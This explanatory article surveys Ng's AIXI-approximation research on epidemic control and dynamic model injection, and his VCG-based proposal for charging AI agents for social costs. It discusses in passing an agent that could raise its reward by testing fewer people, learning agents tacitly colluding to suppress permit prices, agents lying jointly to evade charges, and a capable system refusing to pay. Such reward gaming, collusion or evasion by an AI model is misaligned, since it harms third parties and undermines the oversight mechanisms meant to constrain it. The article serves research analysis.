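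The authors compared their agent with U-Tree, also a baseline in 2010, and PARSS, a 2017 method that splits states when their estimated values differ enough. Both received the same 1,489 features. With *λ* = 1, the new agent beat both at either vaccine strength, and neither baseline improved with experience. The published learning curves clearly show which agent did better, but the size of the difference is harder to judge from them.

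They also varied the vaccine and the cost of infection, and tried replacing their selection method with a random forest, a standard technique that ranks features using many decision trees.

| *λ* | Immunity after one and two doses | Selection method | Features kept | Learnt behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 4 | Decision diagrams | 34 | Quarantined almost constantly and ended the epidemic quickly |
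| 10 | 10, 20 | Decision diagrams | 23 | Mostly vaccinated, with a few quarantines, and ended it more slowly |
| 1 | 2, 4 | Decision diagrams | 29 | Looked almost random but did better than random |
| 1 | 10, 20 | Decision diagrams | 34 | Mostly did nothing |
| 10 | 2, 4 | Random forest | 30 | No clear pattern, and rewards fell |
| 10 | 10, 20 | Random forest | 30 | No clear pattern, and rewards fell |

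These results suggest that the selection method matters a great deal. The decision diagrams kept features that track how fast infections are changing, while the random forest kept none of them. Neither method kept the features that estimated hidden infections with a particle filter, a technique that tracks many guesses about the true state. The authors attributed this to the size of the network, because 100 guesses about 1,133 people soon collapse into a few poor ones. Ng's separate work on factored conditional filtering addresses this problem.

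The agent also made the expensive mistake of repeatedly vaccinating people who had already had two doses, though further doses have no effect. None of the 1,489 features singled out these people, so more experience could not have corrected the mistake.

On four smaller problems the agent matched or beat both baselines, but the feature lists already included tests for the patterns it needed to find. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it, and one of the roughly 1,000 features tested for that situation. In a betting game, the good times to bet were multiples of certain numbers, and the features tested whether the step number was a multiple of various numbers. The 2010 agent could not count in this way, so the logic did extend what such an agent can learn. The experiments show that the program can pick useful features from a long list that someone has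 written, which is easier than inventing them.

### Adding models while the agent runs

The 2022 agent chooses its list of features once, at the start, and never recovers if the list lacks something important. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) therefore lets a person supply new models while the agent is running. The paper appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2024.

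The agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, combines the models with Hedge, a standard algorithm for weighing the advice of several forecasters. After each step, Hedge updates the weight of model *i* by

$$w_{t+1,i} = w_{t,i}\, e^{-\eta\, \ell_{t,i}}$$

where $\ell_{t,i}$ is the model's loss at that step and *η* is the learning rate. The authors used log loss, $\ell_{t,i} = -\ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the reward that actually arrived. With *η* = 1, the exponential is just $p_i$, so after rescaling the update is Bayes' rule.

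Suppose two models start with weights of 1/2, and one gave the observed reward a probability of 0.8 while the other gave it 0.4. Bayes' rule changes their weights to 0.4 and 0.2, which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3. With a learning rate of 1/2, the weights would have been about 0.59 and 0.41, a smaller update than under Bayes' rule.

A new model has no past predictions, so the algorithm treats it as if it had always made the same predictions as the mixture. In the example, the mixture gave the reward a probability of 0.6. If both old models had started with a weight of 1, their weights before rescaling would now be 0.8 and 0.4, and the new model would enter at 0.6, a third of the total. It then gains or loses weight according to its own predictions. When memory runs out, the agent can drop an old model to make room.

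Each model runs its own tree search to estimate the future reward from every action. The agent takes the action whose estimates have the highest weighted average. Only reward predictions affect the weights, so a model can gain weight even if it predicts everything else wrongly.

Yang-Zhao and colleagues proved a bound on how far the agent's estimates of future reward, $V_\xi$, can be from those of the best available models, $V_{\mu_t}$:

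$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[(V_\xi - V_{\mu_t})^2\big] \le 4kH^3 r_{\max}^2 \log |\bar M_T|$$

Here *k* is the number of times the best model changes, *H* is the planning horizon, $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $|\bar M_T|$ is the number of models the agent has ever had. With 5 changes, a horizon of 10, rewards of at most 1 and 100 models, the right-hand side is about 92,000, so the average squared error is certain to fall below 1 only after about that many steps. The average squared error shrinks towards zero if the best model changes less and less often and the number of models does not grow exponentially.

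The theorem assumes that at every step one of the available models describes the world correctly, and that the correct model changes only when a new one arrives. This is a strong assumption for a method meant to deal with missing knowledge. The bound covers the accuracy of the agent's estimates, not the reward it earns.

In the experiments, a program rather than a person supplied the new models. Every 4,000 steps, a new model trained on the previous 4,000 steps replaced the one with the lowest weight. At first, 5% of a model's features came from a list of informative ones and the rest were uninformative. The informative share rose by five percentage points with each new model.

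In results averaged over five runs, DynamicHedgeAIXI did far better than U-Tree and PARSS on the epidemic and on a small taxi-driving problem. It also learnt faster than a version in which each new model inherited the weight of the one it replaced, especially in the taxi problem. In rock-paper-scissors, U-Tree was steadier because two features are enough to describe the game, though DynamicHedgeAIXI eventually played optimally. The experiments show that the agent can use better models when they arrive, but they don't test whether real experts could supply those models at a reasonable cost.

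### What the agents need from people

For the epidemic, the researchers wrote the functions behind the features and also assumed that the agent had a map of the contact network and the general form of the disease model. They suggested that the map could come from census data, telephone records or contact-tracing apps, which raises privacy problems, and they named differential privacy as a topic for later work. Yang-Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that their second method puts a "huge burden of learning" on the human expert. They proposed reducing this burden by running the 2022 selection program on small batches of new features.

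The experiments needed only modest computing power. The 2022 experiments ran on a 12-core desktop processor with 32 gigabytes of memory, and the 2023 experiments on a shared 32-core server. A written feature is also easier to inspect than the weights of a neural network, and an expert can add one directly.

Neither paper compares its agent with deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks to choose actions. The 2022 paper cites a method that combines reinforcement learning with graph neural networks to control processes that spread through networks, including epidemics, but its authors did not run it. They argued that published results are hard to compare because epidemic models differ. This is true, but they could have tested the method on their own simulator. The experiments therefore show an improvement over older ways of building state abstractions, but not whether logical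 features are better than those a neural network would learn.

### AIXI and the safety of today's AI

Ng and his co-authors treat AIXI as a guide to building useful agents. In 2026 other researchers were debating whether it can also help make today's AI safe. AIXI Labs, a new AI safety organisation, bases its research on the claim that agents that keep learning over long periods will behave more like AIXI as they become more powerful. It wants to design safe variants of AIXI, prove things about them, and adapt the successful ones to agents built on language models. It does not study approximations like Ng's, and it acknowledges that its central claim needs a more rigorous argument.

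Two 2026 papers give some reasons to take the claim seriously. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* cites evidence that large neural networks favour simple explanations, as AIXI does in its purest form. *From AGI to ASI* says that training a large enough model to minimise log loss could, in principle, approach AIXI's ideal predictor. It also calls the theory behind AIXI today's best understanding of machine superintelligence in the limit.

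The theory also lets researchers state a safety proposal precisely. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* scales up the rewards an agent usually sees until they are close to the highest it thinks possible. The agent then has little to gain and a lot to lose by trying something unfamiliar, so it is wary of doing so and sometimes hands control to a trusted mentor.

The main objection is that AIXI models the wrong kind of agent. Its goal is to maximise a reward that comes from outside, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises the theory because the theory does not naturally describe agents with other goals. Developers of language models use reward instead as a training signal for the behaviour they want. A trained network may not pursue reward at all, and could have picked up another goal that happened to earn reward in training. Developers also have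 good reason to avoid training methods that produce agents indifferent to what the reward was meant to teach.

Defenders of the theory reply that companies now reward models for success on longer and more varied tasks. They argue that a network generalising well across all of these tasks should end up pursuing success itself, much as AIXI would. AIXI's mathematics cannot establish this prediction about trained networks. Even *From AGI to ASI* accepts that AIXI theory is arguably not the main driver of modern AI.

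*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that even AIXI, the ideal agent, may never learn to act optimally if its starting weights are badly chosen, though adding exploration can help. *AIXI Agent foundations*, a series of posts defending the theory, proposes formalizing limitations like this within the theory and predicts that many can be repaired there.

Ng's epidemic agent is a small example of the problem with reward. Apart from the bonus for ending the epidemic, its reward depends on the number of positive tests, not the number of infections. This did no harm in the experiments because none of the agent's 11 actions changes who gets tested. An agent that also controlled testing could raise its reward at each step by testing fewer people.

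## 2024 to 2026: charging AI agents for the harm they cause

In December 2024 Ng turned from single agents to groups of them. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2024), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, proposed charging AI agents for the harm they do to one another. The paper, revised in April 2025, is Ng's main published statement on AI safety. The three researchers regard many AI catastrophe stories in which a powerful system pursues a narrow goal and ruins everything else as versions of the tragedy of the commons.

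A tragedy of the commons happens when each user of a shared resource gets all the benefit of using it but bears only part of the cost. Suppose ten fishers share a fishery, and an extra catch earns one fisher $100 but costs each of the ten $20 in depleted stock. That fisher gains $80, so they take the catch, and the group as a whole loses $100. If all ten fishers do this, each earns $100 and loses $200.

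### Taxes and permits

Economists have two standard remedies. An authority can tax the harm, here by charging $180 for an extra catch because the other nine boats lose that much. The boats then decide how much to fish at that price. To do this, the authority must know how large the harm is and be able to collect the money. Or it can issue a fixed number of permits and let the boats trade them. This fixes the amount of fishing, and trading determines the price.

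Ng and colleagues build on the permit approach, which is based on the ideas of the economist Ronald Coase. Their paper has the same title as an article he published in 1960. If trading costs nothing and the authority has allocated all the permits, boat owners should keep trading until none can gain without another losing. This avoids having to calculate the right price, but someone still has to choose the number of permits and stop boats from fishing without one.

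### How the mechanism sets the charge

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism calculates charges from what the agents themselves report. The agents in the paper are learners of the AIXI kind. At each step:

1. Every agent reports how much it values each joint action, meaning each combination of the agents' individual actions.
2. The mechanism adds up the reports and picks the joint action with the highest total.
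3. The environment sends each agent an observation and a reward.
4. The mechanism charges each agent the loss it causes the others.

The charge for agent *i* is

$$p_i = \max_{a} \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a) \; - \; \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a^*)$$

where $v_j(a)$ is the value that agent *j* reports for joint action *a*, and $a^*$ is the action the mechanism picked. The first term is the most the other agents could have had if agent *i* had no say. The second is what they get. The agent's gain from the step is its reward minus this charge.

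Suppose a factory's agent values running a noisy machine at 100 and a neighbour's agent values it at −50. Both value leaving it off at 0. Running it has a total value of 50, so the machine runs. The factory pays 50, the harm to the neighbour. The neighbour gets none of this money, because this version of the mechanism only collects payments.

If the neighbour's loss were 150 instead, the machine would stay off and the neighbour would have to pay 100, the benefit the factory lost. The formula doesn't depend on who has a right to what, so preventing someone's gain counts as causing a loss. When Ng and colleagues apply it to a sale, they likewise find that an owner who keeps a good must pay the mechanism whatever the good was worth to the would-be buyer. They call this "slightly odd" and propose two fixes, both of which require the mechanism to subsidise the trade.

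### What an agent should report

In one example, two agents stand at the mouth of a tunnel that has room for only one. At the far end, a sleeping dragon guards a treasure, which the first agent values at 100 and the second at 90. If we ignore the dragon and both agents report these values, the first goes in, pays 90 and gains 10.

When only the first agent anticipates the payment, it calculates that it stands to gain 10 and reports 10. The second agent still reports 90, so the wrong agent goes in, pays 10 and gains 80. If both anticipate payments, the second expects to lose and reports 0, and the first reports 10 and goes in without paying. (The paper gives its gain as 10 here too, but by the paper's own formula it is 100.) So either all the agents should take one another into account or none should.

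Agents can no longer simply ignore one another when there are several steps. In another of the paper's examples, a factory makes one perishable unit at each of two steps. Three agents value a unit at 100, 80 and 60, and the third can't reach the factory until the second step. An agent that ignores the others assumes it will get a unit eventually, so it reports its full value no matter who gets the first one. The options for the first step then tie, and the mechanism may waste the first unit by assigning it to the third agent, which hasn't arrived.

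The authors therefore define an agent's valuation as the reward it expects from now on, minus the payments it expects to make at later steps, given that the mechanism will choose all later actions. The two units then always go to the agents that value them most, and those agents gain 40 and 20 after paying, whichever of them goes first. Together they pay 120 for units worth 180 to them, twice what they would have paid for the same result if they had ignored one another. The authors think the extra payment is needed to make honesty worthwhile.

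They prove that an honest report is an agent's best response if all the others are honest. From any step onwards, an honest agent's expected gain is

$$\sum_{j} v_j(a^*) \; - \; \max_{a} \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a)$$

The agent cannot affect the second term, which depends only on the other agents' reports. The first term is the total value to everyone, which the mechanism maximises if the agent tells the truth. A lie can only make the mechanism choose an action with a lower total.

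They also prove that no agent should expect to lose by taking part. Both results assume that every agent knows exactly how the environment and the mechanism work. The second result also assumes that no agent's valuation is ever negative, which excludes the neighbour in the example above. This restriction is awkward in a theory of harm, because the agents hurt by others' actions most need the guarantee.

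Payments can also give away private information. The agent that paid 90 for the treasure learns exactly what it was worth to its rival. Ng and colleagues describe a version, from earlier work by Zhiyi Huang and Sampath Kannan, that protects each agent's report with differential privacy. It picks each joint action at random with

$$\Pr(a) \propto \exp\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2} \sum_i v_i(a)\Big)$$

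where every valuation is between 0 and 1 and a smaller *ε* gives more privacy. With suitably adjusted payments, honesty is still the best policy. In a small group the privacy is expensive. If *ε* = 1 and the two agents at the tunnel report 1 and 0.9, the right one goes in only 51% of the time. In a large population, where the best action might lead the runner-up by a total of 20, the mechanism would prefer it more than 99.99% of the time. The payments need noise of their own.

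### Agents that are still learning

Real agents know neither the environment nor one another's plans. Ng and his co-authors suggest that each agent use one Bayesian mixture to predict the environment and another to predict its payments, which depend on what the other agents want and do. Each agent would then plan by tree search, as Ng's earlier agents did, but report the value of every action instead of taking the best one. Ng and his co-authors adapt DynamicHedgeAIXI, their 2023 agent, so that its models gain weight by predicting payments as well as rewards. Each agent needs to see the joint actions, but only its own observations, rewards and payments.

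The guarantees are weaker here. Earlier research cited in the paper found that truthfulness is harder to achieve when agents are still learning what they value. Bayesian learners approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs, but only if each has given some probability to the strategies the others use. An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone outside the group of agents.

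The mechanism could do the learning instead. It would estimate the best policy for the whole group and the best policy without each agent in turn, then calculate the charges from the difference. It could learn from everyone's data, whereas an individual agent usually sees only its own. However, this approach seems to require all the agents to plan equally far ahead.

### The paperclip maximiser

Ng and colleagues apply the idea to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI system that is told to make paperclips and converts all available matter into them. They argue that other capable agents would resist such a system. Taking all the steel and preventing anyone from doing so are mutually exclusive actions, so a mechanism can choose between them. As paperclips pile up, each additional one brings the system less reward, while stopping it becomes more valuable to everyone else. Eventually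 the value of stopping exceeds the value of continuing, and production ends.

The authors attach two conditions. The system must not be able to fake its own rewards, and the agents must be on a fairly level playing field. If the welfare of one superintelligent agent outweighs that of all the others, production stops only when that agent wants it to. The authors mention partial lotteries as one way to keep a leading agent from taking everything. They see charges as an addition to giving each system the right goals, and say of the controls that "none in isolation are sufficient; together they may be".

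The argument leaves out much of what makes the thought experiment worrying. A true paperclip maximiser values each extra paperclip as much as the last, so assuming diminishing rewards removes part of the problem. The mechanism also adds up valuations as if every agent measured value in the same units. An agent whose rewards happen to be in the billions would outvote everyone else, pay for their losses and still be far better off. Agents may also have to pay to stop the system. If two agents value stopping it at 60 each and the system values continuing at 100, they win the vote, but the formula charges each of them 40.

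### Two refineries and a cap on pollution

The paper's only experiment involves two oil refineries. Each makes $0.20 per litre before any pollution charge and can produce up to 100 million litres a day, but the second emits twice as much greenhouse gas per litre. The experiment compares three policies: no charge, a fixed price of $190 per ton, and a cap of 15,000 tons a day. Under the cap, the refineries bid for permits in five lots of 3,000, and the winner of each lot pays the loser's bid, which is the simplest form of the VCG mechanism.

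They first had each refinery bid exactly what the next lot was worth to it. The cleaner refinery won 9,000 permits and made $3.1 million, while the dirtier one won 6,000 and made $5.3 million. The cleaner refinery made less because it paid $6.1 million for the first lot, when its rival was also bidding high.

They then replaced these fixed rules with two agents that used Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, rather than one of Ng's AIXI-style designs. Each agent could see how many permits both refineries held and could bid from zero to $8.4 million in steps of $50,000. They trained the agents with three different rewards.

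| Policy | Emissions (tons per day) | Average price per ton | Combined profit ($ million per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 302,664 | None | 40 |
| Fixed price | About 28,000 | $190 | 17.4 |
| Cap, refineries bid what each lot is worth | 15,000 | About $750 | 8.4 |
| Cap, agents learn to maximise their own profit | 15,000 | About $100 | About 18 |
| Cap, agents learn to maximise joint profit | 15,000 | $0 | 19.5 |
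| Cap, agents also gain from each other's losses | 15,000 | About $550 | 1.6 in one run |

The agents that shared a reward learned, without communicating, to bid nothing and let each other win, as one would expect when the reward is their joint profit. More worryingly, agents rewarded only for their own profit also pushed the price down to about $100, far below what the permits were worth to them. Rivalry kept the price up but led to strange bids. In one run, a refinery paid $2.5 million for a lot worth $0.8 million to it, because losing the auction would have cost it even more.

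The cap limited emissions, and so the harm, whatever the agents did. The auction only settled who could pollute and how much they paid. A winning refinery paid for the other refinery's loss from going without the permits, not for the damage to the climate.

### Where the protection fails

Under the VCG mechanism, agents that lie together can harm others without paying for it. Suppose two agents would each gain 10 from an action that costs a third agent 100. If all three are honest, the total is −80 and the mechanism rejects the action. If the first two each claim to value it at 1,000, the mechanism accepts it. Neither pays anything, because the mechanism would have accepted the action on the other's false claim alone.

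Ng and colleagues acknowledge that VCG is open to collusion, and in an appendix they adapt an alternative by Endre Csóka and colleagues in which the agents pay each other. An agent whose report lowers what the others can expect to earn pays them the difference, and one whose report raises it receives the gain. This guarantees each honest agent a particular expected total, whatever the others do, and these totals add up to the most the whole group can earn. Colluders can't gain, because the honest agents keep their shares and the group has nothing more to earn. However, whoever runs the scheme must learn to predict the environment and estimate every agent's valuation, which VCG leaves to the agents.

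People who report no valuation are a harder problem, because the mechanism gives their losses no weight. As a partial answer, the paper's framework can treat a shared resource as an agent that takes no actions and whose reward depends on how much the others consume. An AI agent could also learn its owner's preferences from human feedback and report on the owner's behalf. But somebody has to decide the reward for a river, or for people not yet born, and that decision determines the charge. The mechanism then still needs the official estimate of harm that the market was supposed to make unnecessary.

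The charges also depend on what agents predict before an action, not on the harm it causes. In the tunnel example, an agent that can plan only 50 steps ahead places no value on a treasure 100 steps away. Similarly, an agent that fails to foresee an injury reports no loss, and nobody pays for it. Learning can correct this for harms that happen often, but not for a catastrophe that happens once. Differences in foresight may also favour some agents over others. The paper cites a theorem that if agents discount the future at different rates, an efficient system ends up doing what the most patient agent wants.

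The authors concede that there is "no fundamental way to enforce" the mechanism outside platforms built for the purpose, and that it would not work on highly capable agents operating "in the wild". This seriously weakens the paperclip argument, since a system able to seize the world's resources could also refuse to pay for them. The authors defend the proposal as an ideal against which to judge more practical methods, such as recommending actions without enforcing them. It looks most useful where an operator already controls what agents can do. They suggest, for example, using it to regulate the algorithms that set prices on e-commerce platforms.

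In a 2026 workshop paper, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues similarly argued that individually well-aligned agents can produce unsafe results together when they share finite resources. They drew a broader conclusion, that researchers should study groups of agents as governed systems whose institutions shape how the group behaves. A VCG mechanism is an unusually precise example of such an institution, but it assumes much of what a wider theory of institutions would have to explain, including who belongs to the group and why its members obey.

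Ng lists AI safety among his research interests on his homepage, *A/Prof Kee Siong Ng*. His published work in the field proposes technical mechanisms rather than policy or assurance frameworks.
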